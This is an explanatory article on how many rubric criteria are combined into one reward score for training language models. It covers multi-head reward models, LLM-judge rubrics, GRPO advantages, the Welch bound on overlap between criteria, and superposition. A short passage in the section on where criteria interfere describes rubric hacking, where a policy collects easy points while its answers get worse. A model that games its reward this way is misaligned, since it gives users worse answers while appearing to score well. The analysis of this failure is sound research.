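# Interference between rubric criteria when many quality dimensions share one reward score

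## How many quality criteria become one reward score

After a language model learns to predict text, developers train it to answer people well, and much of this later training is reinforcement learning. The model in training, called the policy, writes a response, a scorer grades it, and an optimizer adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. For arithmetic, the scorer can be a short program that checks the answer. No such program exists for medical advice or essays, and developers usually want these to meet several requirements at once, such as accuracy, safety, clarity, and brevity. A criterion is one such requirement, stated so that a scorer can check it, for example "cites a source for each claim". Because the optimizer uses a single number per response, developers must combine the criteria into one score, and the criteria may interfere with one another as a result.

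### Reward models and the single number

Where no program will do, the usual scorer is a reward model: a model that scores responses so that developers can train another model on the scores. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard construction. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one that a person preferred. They take a language model and attach a small linear layer, the head, which turns the model's final internal vector into one score, $r$. Training then fits the scores to the labels through the Bradley–Terry formula, an old statistical model of pairwise comparison:

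$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

A lead of one point gives A a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of two points gives it an 88% chance. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it.

A preference label doesn't record the reason for the preference, so someone who chose a response for its accuracy and someone who chose it for its brevity produce the same label. Wolfe points out in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that developers could collect separate preferences for each criterion, but they would then have to gather far more data and maintain a reward model for each one.

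Reinforcement learning needs a single reward score because its goal is to maximize expected reward, which requires comparing responses overall. If one response is more accurate and another is shorter, they can't be ranked until someone decides how much brevity makes up for a given loss of accuracy. Scalarization settles this by combining the criteria into a single number, or scalar, usually with a weighted sum. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) split quality into many criteria but note that the optimizer still "receives only a scalar reward".

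### Several heads on one vector

A language model turns a prompt and a response into long lists of numbers, layer by layer. The list at the last layer, at the final piece of text, is the hidden vector $h$, and its length is the hidden width, $D$. In Skywork-Reward, one of two 8-billion-parameter reward models that Nadaf examined in *reward-lens* (2026), $D$ is 4,096. A head is another list of the same length, $w$. The score is the dot product of the two lists (multiply first entry by first entry, second by second, and so on, then add up the products) plus a constant:

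$$r = w \cdot h + b$$

A multi-attribute reward model puts several heads on the same $h$, one for each quality attribute. An early and much-studied example is ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. Its 19 heads predict ratings for attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A second, smaller network takes the prompt and outputs 19 weights that add up to 1, and the reward is the weighted sum of the head scores. Because the weights depend on the prompt, safety can count for more on a dangerous request than on a math problem. Wang and colleagues started from a reward model that already predicted overall preference, froze it, and fitted only the heads. The heads could therefore use only the directions already present in $h$, which had been trained for one overall judgment.

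A two-coordinate example shows the effect of sharing a vector. Let the accuracy head be $(1, 0)$ and the clarity head $(0.6, 0.8)$, both of length 1. A response with $h = (1, 2)$ gets 1 for accuracy and $0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2$ for clarity. If an edit moves $h$ one unit along the accuracy direction, to $(2, 2)$, accuracy rises to 2 and clarity also rises by 0.6, to 2.8. That 0.6 is the cosine of the angle between the two heads, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle, and −1 opposite directions. Nadaf's software labels two reward directions aligned when their cosine is above 0.5, orthogonal when it is within 0.2 of zero, and in conflict when it is below −0.3.

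Suppose we add a third head for brevity, $(0, 1)$. It is at a right angle to the accuracy head, but the clarity head is exactly 0.6 times the accuracy head plus 0.8 times the brevity head, so the accuracy and brevity scores determine the clarity score, apart from the constants. Only two of the three scores can vary independently. The rank of a set of vectors is the largest number of them you can choose so that none is a weighted sum of the others, which is two here. Vectors with $D$ coordinates can never have a rank above $D$. In a plane, a third vector cannot be at right angles to two that are already at right angles to each other. When $K$ criteria outnumber the dimensions available to them, the Welch bound gives the least overlap that some pair must have.

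Crowding starts only when $K$ exceeds $m$, the number of independent directions in the hidden vector along which the quality scores vary (the reward-relevant dimensions). $m$ can be far below $D$, because the vector also holds grammar, topic, language and other information, and the scores may vary along only a few of its directions. Nineteen heads could therefore be crowded even though 4,096 dimensions have ample room for all of them at right angles.

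Heads at right angles can still give scores that rise and fall together, because the qualities they score can vary together across responses. Covariance measures this. It is the average, over all responses, of the product of the two scores' deviations from their means. Dividing it by both scores' standard deviations gives a correlation between −1 and 1. For $K$ criteria, the covariances form a $K$-by-$K$ matrix whose rank is the number of independent ways the scores vary across those responses. Wang and colleagues found that most of their attributes correlated strongly with verbosity. Before adding the scores, they subtracted from each of the other scores a multiple of the verbosity score, chosen to bring the correlation to zero on a reference dataset. The correlation alone does not show whether the head directions overlapped or longer answers in the data were also better on the other attributes.

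### A rubric and a judge

The other common design has no heads for individual criteria. A rubric is a weighted list of criteria in ordinary language, often written for a single prompt. An LLM judge, a language model prompted to decide whether a response meets a criterion, supplies the scores. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, combine the verdicts with a normalized weighted sum:

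$$r = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{K} w_j c_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds criterion $j$ met and 0 if not, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1 whatever the length of the rubric.

One of their medical prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The table applies four criteria from the prompt's rubric to two invented responses, using the weights that Gunjal and colleagues assign to the categories "essential", "important" and "optional".

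| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula for the bicarbonate requirement | 1.0 | met | met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 1.0 | not met | met |
| Explains why only a partial correction is safe at first | 0.7 | met | not met |
| Interprets the patient's base deficit | 0.3 | met | not met |
| Reward | | 2.0 / 3.0 = 0.67 | 2.0 / 3.0 = 0.67 |

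Response A omits the dose that the question asked for, yet it ties with a response that gives it. With equal weights, which *RubricArmor* (2026) uses, A would score 0.75 and the other response 0.50. Four yes-or-no criteria allow sixteen patterns of verdicts, but the weights in the table produce only ten different totals.

The formula has variants. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same sum but uses simple rules to check criteria such as word count. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a version that gives negative weights to things a response should avoid. It divides by the positive weights only and clips the result to between 0 and 1. Gunjal and colleagues instead phrase pitfalls positively ("avoids misinformation") and give each a weight of 0.9.

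The judge can also receive the criteria in different ways. Gunjal and colleagues use the term explicit aggregation for having the judge evaluate each criterion independently and then combining the scores with a formula. This requires many more requests to the judge. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written answers to medical questions, used 41,180 separate requests to GPT-4.1 to grade 3,474 answers. Bhattarai and colleagues use fewer calls by putting the whole rubric into one prompt and asking for a score on every criterion. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads all the criteria and returns a single rating from 1 to 10, so it weighs the criteria itself and nobody sets the weights by hand. Gunjal and colleagues found that this produced the strongest policies overall in their experiments, and they describe fixed weighted sums as easier to control but sometimes brittle.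 In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model that reads a rubric alongside two responses and picks the better one without scoring each criterion separately.

When each criterion goes to the judge in its own request, the criterion's text is part of the input, so the judge computes a new hidden vector for each request. An argument about interference between $K$ heads that share a single vector $h$ therefore does not automatically apply to rubrics.

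### How large rubrics get

Gunjal and colleagues asked a language model for 7 to 20 criteria per prompt and got an average of 7.5 in both medicine and science. According to a comparison in *ClinConsensus* (2026), the HealthBench benchmark has 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians, with a median of 11 per conversation. *ClinConsensus* is itself a Chinese medical benchmark, with a fixed 30 criteria per case. RubricHub, the 2026 dataset of Li and colleagues, covers about 110,000 prompts and averages more than 30 criteria in writing and medicine. *Rubricon* (2026), a method for generating rubrics automatically, averages 41.9 criteria on a benchmark where human experts wrote an average of 30.5.

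$K$ is usually around ten for one response and sometimes thirty or forty, but a whole training run involves far more criteria. The dataset in *ARES* (2026) has a median of 11 criteria per question and 1,108,163 in total. Many of these are surely near-duplicates with different wording, but the policy has to satisfy them all with one set of parameters.

There are decent reasons to use long rubrics. Bhattarai and colleagues show that adding the verdicts averages out the judge's errors if those errors are independent across criteria and equally large. With the four weights in the table, the noise variance of the total would be about 3.5 times smaller than that of a single verdict. Errors that the criteria share do not average out. Experiments also give some support to fuller rubrics. When Gunjal and colleagues trained on only the essential criteria, the policy scored 34.9% on a held-out part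 of HealthBench, against 37.2% with the full rubrics. Li and colleagues raised a model's HealthBench score from 47.7 to 62.1 by rewriting the rubrics for an existing set of medical questions, but the new rubrics had harder and more specific criteria as well as a different list. These results don't rule out interference, but they do mean that a longer list can help on balance, and that a claim that too many criteria caused a bad result needs evidence.

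### Training on the total

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), is a widely used optimizer for rubric rewards. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of responses, 16 in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each response's total score and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. The result, called the advantage, sets how strongly training pushes the policy toward or away from that response. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with five answers to a math problem, three right (reward 1) and two wrong (reward 0). The average is 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.49, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +0.82 and each wrong one about −1.22. Every token, or small piece of text, in a response receives the same advantage. Responses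 A and B from the table have the same total score, so they would get the same advantage in the same group, even though only one includes the dose. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proves that the divisor in the rubric formula cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so only the relative sizes of the weights matter within a group.

### Where criteria can interfere

Interference here means a change in one criterion's score or training outcome caused by another criterion. Suppose a model represents quality along $m$ independent directions and has to serve $K$ criteria, with $K$ greater than $m$. Must some of the criteria interfere? If so, how much of the interference follows from the mathematics, and how much from the data, the judge or the weights, all of which a developer could change? All four can make two criteria's scores move together, so they are hard to tell apart from the scores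 alone, but they need different remedies.

The first is the representation. When heads overlap on a shared vector, any change to one partly changes the others, as with clarity and accuracy above. This is called crosstalk, and it is the only one of the four to which the comparison of $K$ with $m$ applies directly.

Criteria can also interfere during scoring, though no theorem about dimensions makes this inevitable. A judge that likes a response in general may score it too highly on criteria it does not meet, which psychologists call a halo effect. Training data in which good qualities tend to occur together can cause the same error in a reward model's heads.

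The next step adds the verdicts into one total. The individual verdicts on Responses A and B don't change, but the total no longer shows which response gave the dose. Two criteria are enough for this to happen, so $m$ hardly matters. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls the underlying property compensation, meaning that points from easy criteria make up for a miss on the one that mattered.

The last step is training, which changes the policy in whatever way raises the total. The policy can therefore do worse on one criterion to gain on others, and if it collects easy points while its answers get worse, this is rubric hacking. Some of this depends on the optimizer. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to describe images faithfully, standardizes each positive criterion separately across the group. It then applies that criterion's advantage only to part of the response, chosen using the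 sentence the judge cited in support. But the criteria still share the policy's parameters, so an update for one can change how the policy does on the others.

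## The least possible overlap when criteria outnumber dimensions

The accuracy, clarity and brevity heads had to overlap because a plane can contain only two directions at right angles. A short calculation gives the least possible overlap among $K$ directions in a smaller number of dimensions $m$. The information theorist Lloyd Welch published this bound in 1974, in work on communication signals that a receiver would not confuse.

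The calculation uses only the part of each head that affects how responses compare. The heads $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(1, 0, -1)$ are at right angles, but if the third coordinate of $h$ is the same for every response, they rank all responses identically because only their first coordinates matter. The calculation therefore removes any part of each head outside the $m$ reward-relevant dimensions and divides the rest by its length before comparing heads. A cosine computed over all 4,096 coordinates of a hidden vector can miss this overlap.

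### Deriving the bound

Call the resulting unit vectors $u_1, \dots, u_K$, and put their dot products in a $K$-by-$K$ table, the Gram matrix:

$$G_{ij} = u_i \cdot u_j$$

Each diagonal entry is 1 because each vector has length 1. The other entries are the cosines between pairs of heads, and we want to know how small they can all be.

The derivation uses the $K$ eigenvalues of $G$, which describe how strongly the matrix stretches space along $K$ perpendicular directions. They add up to the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries), which is $K$. None of them is negative, and at most $m$ are nonzero, because vectors with $m$ coordinates give a Gram matrix of rank at most $m$. Their squares add up to the sum of the squares of all the entries in $G$.

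So we have at most $m$ nonzero numbers with a total of $K$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, at $K/m$ each. Therefore

$$\sum_{i,j} (u_i \cdot u_j)^2 = \sum_i \lambda_i^2 \;\ge\; \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{m} = \frac{K^2}{m}$$

The diagonal entries contribute $K$ to the left-hand side. Subtracting them leaves the total squared overlap, which counts each pair of heads twice:

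$$\sum_{i \neq j} (u_i \cdot u_j)^2 \;\ge\; \frac{K^2}{m} - K = \frac{K(K-m)}{m}$$

There are $K(K-1)$ entries off the diagonal. The largest squared overlap can't be smaller than the average one, so dividing by $K(K-1)$ and taking the square root gives the Welch bound:

$$\max_{i \neq j} |u_i \cdot u_j| \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{K-m}{m(K-1)}}$$

Murdock, Cazenavette and Lucey (2021), in *Reframing Neural Networks*, derive it the same way. For the three heads in the plane, the Gram matrix has eigenvalues 2, 1 and 0, which add up to 3. The squares of the eigenvalues add up to 5, so the total squared overlap is $5 - 3 = 2$. Computing it directly from the cosines of 0.6, 0.8 and 0 gives the same total, $2 \times (0.36 + 0.64 + 0) = 2$. The least possible total is $3 \times 1/2 = 1.5$. Three directions spaced 120 degrees apart reach it, with eigenvalues 1.5, 1.5 and 0 and a cosine of −0.5 for every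 pair. The largest overlap falls from 0.8 to 0.5, which is the Welch bound for three vectors in a plane.

### Nineteen criteria

If quality took up only five dimensions of ArmoRM's hidden vector, some pair of its 19 heads would have to overlap by at least $\sqrt{14/90}$, or 0.39. With ten dimensions the lower bound is 0.22, and with 19 or more it is zero. Nadaf's software, which uses a cutoff of 0.2, could label every pair orthogonal only if quality took up at least 12 dimensions.

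Adding more criteria raises the floor, as Murdock and colleagues note, but the rise soon levels off. In five dimensions, the floor is 0.20 for six criteria, 0.33 for ten, 0.39 for 19 and 0.42 for 40, and it never exceeds $1/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.45. However, the sum of each criterion's squared overlaps with all the others keeps growing. On average it is at least $K/m - 1$, which is 2.8 for 19 criteria and 7 for 40. A long list therefore causes trouble mainly because many moderate overlaps accumulate. If all 4,096 dimensions were available, even a million heads would have a floor of only 0.016.

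The bound doesn't determine the sign of the overlap. Two heads with a cosine of +0.39 tend to rise together, while at −0.39 one tends to fall as the other rises. The total conflict among the heads has a separate limit. The squared length of the sum of all $K$ unit vectors equals the sum of all the entries of $G$, and it can't be negative, so the average cosine between different heads is at least $-1/(K-1)$, or −0.056 for 19 heads. Some pairs can still conflict sharply, but other pairs must then point the same way, so forced overlap doesn't mean that most criteria must work against each other.

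Heads can be arranged so that their total squared overlap reaches the floor, which happens when all $m$ nonzero eigenvalues are equal. Mathematicians call this arrangement a unit-norm tight frame. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of five directions forming a regular pentagon. Their total squared overlap is 7.5, the minimum for five vectors in a plane.

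The Welch bound on the worst pair's overlap is harder to reach. For five directions in a plane the bound is 0.61, but the best arrangement, the pentagon, has a largest overlap of 0.81. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* that a set of vectors meets the bound exactly when it is a tight frame in which every pair overlaps equally. At most $m(m+1)/2$ vectors can do this in $m$ dimensions. The limit in five dimensions is 15, so nineteen heads must have a worst pair somewhat above their bound of 0.39.

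### Storing a criterion and reading it

So far the bound has compared heads with each other. Whether a score picks up the wrong criterion also depends on how the network encodes the criteria in $h$, which involves a second set of vectors. In the simplest model, each response has a true value $f_j$ on criterion $j$, and the hidden vector is a weighted sum:

$$h = \sum_{j=1}^{K} f_j s_j$$

Here $s_j$ is the storing vector for criterion $j$, the direction in which $h$ moves when a response improves on that criterion and on nothing else. The head $w_i$ is the reading vector. Leaving out the constant, its score is

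$$w_i \cdot h = (w_i \cdot s_i) f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot s_j) f_j$$

The first term is the signal and the sum is the crosstalk. Shi and colleagues distinguish the two sets of vectors because choosing different heads can reduce the crosstalk without changing what the network has stored.

Suppose the storing vectors are $(1, 0)$ for accuracy and $(0.6, 0.8)$ for clarity. If each head equals its criterion's storing vector, one extra point of accuracy adds 0.6 to the clarity score. Replacing the heads with $(1, -0.75)$ for accuracy and $(0, 1.25)$ for clarity removes this crosstalk, even though the storing vectors overlap as much as before. The new accuracy head has a dot product of 1 with the accuracy vector and $0.6 - 0.6 = 0$ with the clarity vector. The new clarity head has a dot product of 0 with the accuracy vector and 1 with the clarity vector.

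This works whenever no storing vector is a weighted sum of the others, which requires $K \le m$. But it makes the scores more sensitive to noise. The new heads have length 1.25, so random variation in $h$ produces about 56% more variance in each score than heads of length 1 would.

When $K$ exceeds $m$, no choice of heads removes all the crosstalk. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Linear-Readout Floors and Threshold Recovery in Computation in Superposition*, prove a version of the Welch bound for this case, which they call the "Biorthogonal Welch Floor". They assume that $w_i \cdot s_i = 1$ for every criterion, so that an improvement of one point always adds one point to the criterion's own score. For any heads and storing vectors that satisfy this condition,

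$$\sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot s_j)^2 \;\ge\; \frac{K(K-m)}{m}$$

The products $w_i \cdot s_j$ form a $K$-by-$K$ matrix $M$ with trace $K$ and rank at most $m$, as before. $M$ needn't be symmetric, so the proof uses singular values instead of eigenvalues. The trace can't exceed the sum of the singular values, so by Cauchy–Schwarz the squared entries again sum to at least $K^2/m$. The earlier bound on the largest entry still holds. With 19 criteria in five dimensions, a one-point change in at least one criterion must move another criterion's score by 0.39 or more.

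Borobia and colleagues also measured how close real sets of directions come to this floor. They used 40 published sparse autoencoders, which describe a language model's hidden vectors using many more directions than the vectors have coordinates. On a scale where 1 is the floor, sets of random directions scored between 1.0000 and 1.0005, and the trained sets scored between 1.0055 and 1.2018. The trained directions represent all kinds of text features, so the figures don't transfer directly to quality heads, but they make it plausible that a crowded representation has crosstalk close to the minimum even if nobody designed it that way.

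Reaching the floor doesn't show that a design is good, though. Borobia and colleagues point out that repeating one set of perpendicular directions also reaches it. For example, ten criteria in five dimensions could lie along five perpendicular directions, with two criteria sharing each direction. The total squared overlap would be 10, the least possible, yet no readout could distinguish the two criteria that share a direction.

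### How much of each criterion is lost

Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate the loss of information with colors. They store amounts of red, green and blue along three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. A dark red with one third of full red and no green or blue lands on the same point as a salmon with full red and two thirds each of green and blue, so a readout has to return the same answer for both.

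The average loss depends on how the criteria vary. Suppose their true values have mean zero and equal variance, are uncorrelated with one another, and are the only things that affect $h$. We measure squared errors in units of one criterion's variance. If each head is a unit vector equal to its criterion's storing vector (a tied readout), the expected squared errors add up to the total squared overlap, because the cross terms between uncorrelated criteria average to zero. The total expected squared error is therefore at least $K(K-m)/m$.

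For 19 criteria in five dimensions, that is 53.2, or 2.8 per criterion. Always predicting the average value, regardless of the response, would give an error of only 1 per criterion.

Choosing the heads separately (an untied readout) does much better. A perfect readout would make $M$ the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the identity has $K$ singular values of 1. A matrix of rank $m$ can match at most $m$ of those and must miss the rest, so the total error of any linear readout is at least

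$$K - m$$

With 19 criteria and five dimensions, the best linear readout has an error of 14 out of a total variance of 19, so about 74% of the variance is lost.

Shi and colleagues show that when the storing vectors form a unit-norm tight frame, the tied error is exactly $K/m$ times the best linear error, or 3.8 times in this example. The best head for each criterion is then its storing vector multiplied by $m/K$, about 0.26. This scaling weakens the signal but also reduces the crosstalk, so the head's total error can be below the figure in the Biorthogonal Welch Floor, which applies only to heads that pass on the full signal.

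Scaling a head down changes its error but not how it ranks responses. With either set of heads, the correlation between a criterion's score and its true value is $\sqrt{m/K}$, or 0.51 here. Since a reward model is used to compare responses, the 74% loss is a better measure of the damage than the much larger tied error.

The minimum of $K - m$ doesn't depend on sharing the dimensions evenly. A network that stored five criteria perfectly and ignored the other 14 would also have a total error of 14. For a linear readout of uncorrelated criteria, then, overlap doesn't reduce the total error and only spreads it across more criteria. Developers might still prefer the even spread, since a reward model with no information about safety could be worse than one with rough information about every criterion.

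Shi and colleagues caution that these bounds concern the recovery of individual values and don't directly limit performance on a later task. If developers fix the weights in advance and care only about the total score, the network can store that total along one direction, and one head can read it without error however many criteria it combines. Crowding becomes a problem when someone needs the individual scores, either to combine them with weights that change with the prompt, as in ArmoRM, or to find out why a response scored badly.

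### When the criteria vary together

The error of $K - m$ depends heavily on the assumption that the criteria are uncorrelated. Suppose instead that their true values vary in only $m$ directions. We can then write the list of values as $f = Bz$, where $z$ holds $m$ numbers that change from response to response and $B$ is a fixed $K$-by-$m$ matrix. If $S$ is the matrix whose columns are the storing vectors, the hidden vector is

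$$h = Sf = SBz$$

The product $SB$ has $m$ rows and $m$ columns. As long as it has an inverse, a linear readout can recover every criterion exactly:

$$f = B(SB)^{-1}h$$

The error is zero, even if $K$ is 19 and $m$ is 5.

Suppose clarity actually equals 0.6 times accuracy plus 0.8 times brevity. The network can store accuracy on one coordinate and brevity on the other. The three heads from the plane then give the right value for every criterion, and clarity needs no storing vector of its own. The Welch bound still holds, and the accuracy and clarity heads still have a cosine of 0.6. But the overlap causes no scoring error, because accuracy is part of clarity under this definition. A large cosine between two heads is therefore weak evidence of a fault unless we also know how the criteria are related.

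Most real cases lie between these two. In general, the smallest linear error that any network with $m$ dimensions could achieve is the sum of the $K - m$ smallest eigenvalues of the criteria's covariance matrix. For 19 criteria with unit variance and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, one eigenvalue is 10 and the other eighteen are 0.5, so with five dimensions the loss is $14 \times 0.5 = 7$ out of 19, or 37%. At a correlation of 0.8, it falls to 15%. Estimating the loss therefore requires knowing roughly how correlated the criteria are, as well as how many there are, and $m$ itself has to be measured on actual reward models. Criteria may also be easier to recover when only a few are active in any one response, because nonlinear decoders can exploit that sparsity.

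This way of avoiding overlap may fail on new responses, because a covariance matrix describes only the responses it was computed from. Accuracy, brevity and clarity might be correlated in the responses used to train the reward model but vary separately in those the policy writes later. A network with only two dimensions for the three criteria could not then represent an answer as clear but neither accurate nor brief.

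### Counting verdicts

Rubric scores are often pass or fail, which is a weaker requirement on the representation than predicting an exact value. Suppose criterion $i$ passes when $w_i \cdot h + b_i$ is above zero. The hidden vectors where the verdict changes form a boundary, which is a line if $m$ is 2, a plane if $m$ is 3, and a hyperplane in higher dimensions. The $K$ boundaries divide the space into regions. All the hidden vectors in a region get the same list of verdicts, so the number of regions is the number of verdict patterns that the heads can produce.

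In a plane, one line makes two regions and a second line makes four. A third line crosses the first two at different points, which divide it into three pieces, and each piece cuts an existing region in two. That makes seven regions, one short of the eight patterns that three verdicts could form. *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) uses this line-by-line argument to count the regions that a layer of a neural network creates. The general result is Zaslavsky's theorem, which puts the number of regions at no more than

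$$\binom{K}{0} + \binom{K}{1} + \dots + \binom{K}{m}$$

where $\binom{K}{i}$ is the number of ways to choose $i$ criteria out of $K$. For ten criteria in three dimensions the sum is $1 + 10 + 45 + 120 = 176$, out of 1,024 conceivable patterns. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) adds that the count reaches this maximum only if the boundaries are in general position, which in a plane means that no two lines are parallel and no three meet at a point. A wide hidden vector doesn't help if the heads use few of its directions. According to *On the Expressive Power of Neural Networks* (2023), the upper limit in the sum is the rank of the weight matrix.

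If the pass mark for each criterion in the clarity example is 1, a response that passes on both accuracy and brevity has a clarity score above 1.4, so it can't fail on clarity. The other seven patterns of passes and fails are possible. If every pass mark is zero, it is also impossible to fail on accuracy and brevity but pass on clarity. *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck* (Grivas, Vergari and Lopez, 2023) gives the formula for this case, in which all the boundaries run through the origin. By that formula, six of the eight patterns are possible for three criteria in a plane, and only 92 of 1,024 for ten criteria in three dimensions.

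For 19 criteria, the bounds on overlap, linear error and verdicts compare as follows. The middle column assumes uncorrelated criteria with equal variance.

| Dimensions ($m$) | Floor on the largest overlap | Variance lost by the best linear readout | Most verdict patterns possible, out of 524,288 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.39 | 74% | 16,664 (3.2%) |
| 10 | 0.22 | 47% | 354,522 (68%) |
| 15 | 0.12 | 21% | 523,128 (99.8%) |
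| 18 | 0.06 | 5% | 524,287 (all but one) |
| 19 | 0 | 0% | 524,288 (all) |

With 15 dimensions, nearly every pattern of verdicts is possible, although a linear readout still loses a fifth of the variance. Each verdict depends only on which side of a boundary $h$ falls, so large errors in the underlying value often don't change it. A pattern also counts as possible even if the region of $h$ that produces it is tiny.

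A pattern that a model can't produce matters only if it is the correct one for some real response. Grivas and colleagues tested this on a medical dataset, MIMIC-III, in which a model assigns diagnosis codes to hospital notes. There are 8,921 codes, each with its own yes-or-no head, and all the heads share one vector. The researchers trained models with vectors of different widths and checked whether any input could produce each combination of codes in the test set. With 50 dimensions, only 1,515 of the 3,371 combinations were possible. With 100 dimensions, 3,137 were possible, and with 200, 3,370 were. So the limit does exclude combinations that occur in practice, but the model needed far fewer dimensions than it had codes, partly because no note had more than 80 codes.

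Grivas and colleagues also prove that, for any number of criteria, suitably arranged heads in $2k + 1$ dimensions can produce every pattern with at most $k$ passes. The heads' boundaries run through the origin, so reversing the sign of $h$ reverses every verdict, and the same heads can also produce every pattern with at most $k$ failures. Three dimensions are therefore enough to single out any one failed criterion, whether there are ten criteria or a thousand. With a thousand, however, the regions of $h$ that produce these patterns are so narrow that a slight error in $h$ can change the verdict.

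## When overlapping criteria can still be read separately

The errors that overlap causes depend heavily on how often the two criteria matter in the same response, but the lower bounds on overlap do not. For example, a criterion about drug doses and one about computer code seldom matter in the same answer, so a network can store both along a single line and still tell them apart nearly every time.

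A criterion is active in a response when its value isn't zero. For a criterion that describes a flaw, zero means the flaw is absent or the criterion doesn't apply. Criteria are sparse if only a few are active in any one response, and dense if most are.

### Two flaws on one line

The survey by Shi and colleagues works through the smallest case, with two features and one dimension. For a reward, the features could be two flaws: a wrong drug dose ($f_1$) and a program loop that never ends ($f_2$). Each flaw is present (1) with probability $p$, independently of the other, and otherwise absent (0). The network stores them in opposite directions:

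$$h = f_1 - f_2$$

So $h$ is 1 for a wrong dose alone, −1 for an endless loop alone, and 0 for neither. A ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, can separate the flaws: $\text{ReLU}(h)$ gives the dose flaw and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$ gives the loop flaw. The readout is wrong only when a response has both flaws, because they cancel to zero and it misses both. This happens with probability $p^2$. If each flaw occurs in 1% of responses, both occur in one response in 10,000, and the readout explains 99% of each flaw's variance.

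No linear readout can explain more than half of the variance in either flaw, however rare the flaws are. The best linear estimate of the dose flaw is $p + h/2$, which rises by half a point for a wrong dose and falls by half a point for an endless loop. The best linear estimate of the loop flaw is $p - h/2$. The estimates always add to $2p$, so a reward that subtracted both would subtract the same amount from every response and penalize neither flaw. With the ReLU readouts, the total penalty is $|h|$, which is one point for either flaw alone.

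A linear score can still give correct verdicts if a threshold is applied to it. The rule "the dose is wrong if $h$ is above 0.5" fails only when both flaws are present, like the ReLU. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) points out that such a rule can sometimes identify the active features without error even when features outnumber dimensions. But ArmoRM adds up the raw scores of its heads without applying a threshold first, so any crosstalk directly affects the reward.

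This arrangement also requires the criterion values to have the same sign. If each criterion instead counted +1 when met, −1 when violated and 0 when irrelevant, $h = 1$ could mean either that the dose is right or that the loop never ends, and no readout could distinguish the two cases.

The network could instead use its one dimension for the dose flaw and always report that the loop flaw is absent. The expected squared error would then be $p$, compared with $2p^2$ for sharing, so sharing is better when $p$ is below one half. If the network output the average for the flaw it didn't store, the threshold would be one third.

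Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, distinguish two kinds of interference between features that share dimensions. In alternating interference, only one feature is active, and the readout has to identify which. In simultaneous interference, both are active. If two independent features are each active on 5% of inputs, exactly one is active on 9.5% of inputs and both are active on 0.25%. As features become rarer, the benefit of storing them and the harm from alternating interference both shrink in proportion to $p$, the probability that a feature is active, but the harm from simultaneous interference shrinks with $p^2$. Gurnee and colleagues infer that simultaneous interference mostly determines whether sharing is worthwhile. They also argue that graded features are harder to share than yes-or-no features, because a small value of the right feature can look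 like leakage from a large value of the wrong one.

### Three criteria in a plane

Shi and colleagues' other example stores three criteria, each with a value of zero or more, in directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. The readout takes the dot product of $h$ with each direction and applies a ReLU.

| True values | Dot products | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
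| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one criterion is active, the readout is exact at any strength. When two are active, it identifies the right criteria but gives them at half strength. When all three are equally active, their directions cancel and $h$ is the same as for a response with none active, so no decoder can distinguish those two cases.

A better decoder can fix the second row. The lists (1, 1, 0), (1.5, 1.5, 0.5) and (2, 2, 1) all produce the same $h$, and a decoder that chooses the list with the smallest total returns the first. In the earlier color example, it would choose the dark red over the salmon. This method, called sparse decoding, gives the right answer as long as the true list has few enough active entries. It still fails on the third row, where it returns three zeros.

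### What small networks learn

Researchers had long suspected that neural networks exploit sparsity in this way, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in networks small enough to inspect. Each input was a list of made-up features, each of them zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compressed the list into $m$ numbers and tried to reconstruct it with a linear readout, a bias and a ReLU. Errors on some features counted more than errors on others.

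With five features and two dimensions, how many features the network stored depended on how often they were active. When all five were always active, the network gave each of the two most important features its own dimension and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two opposite pairs and dropped the fifth. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. A network without the ReLU stored only the $m$ most important features at every level of sparsity.

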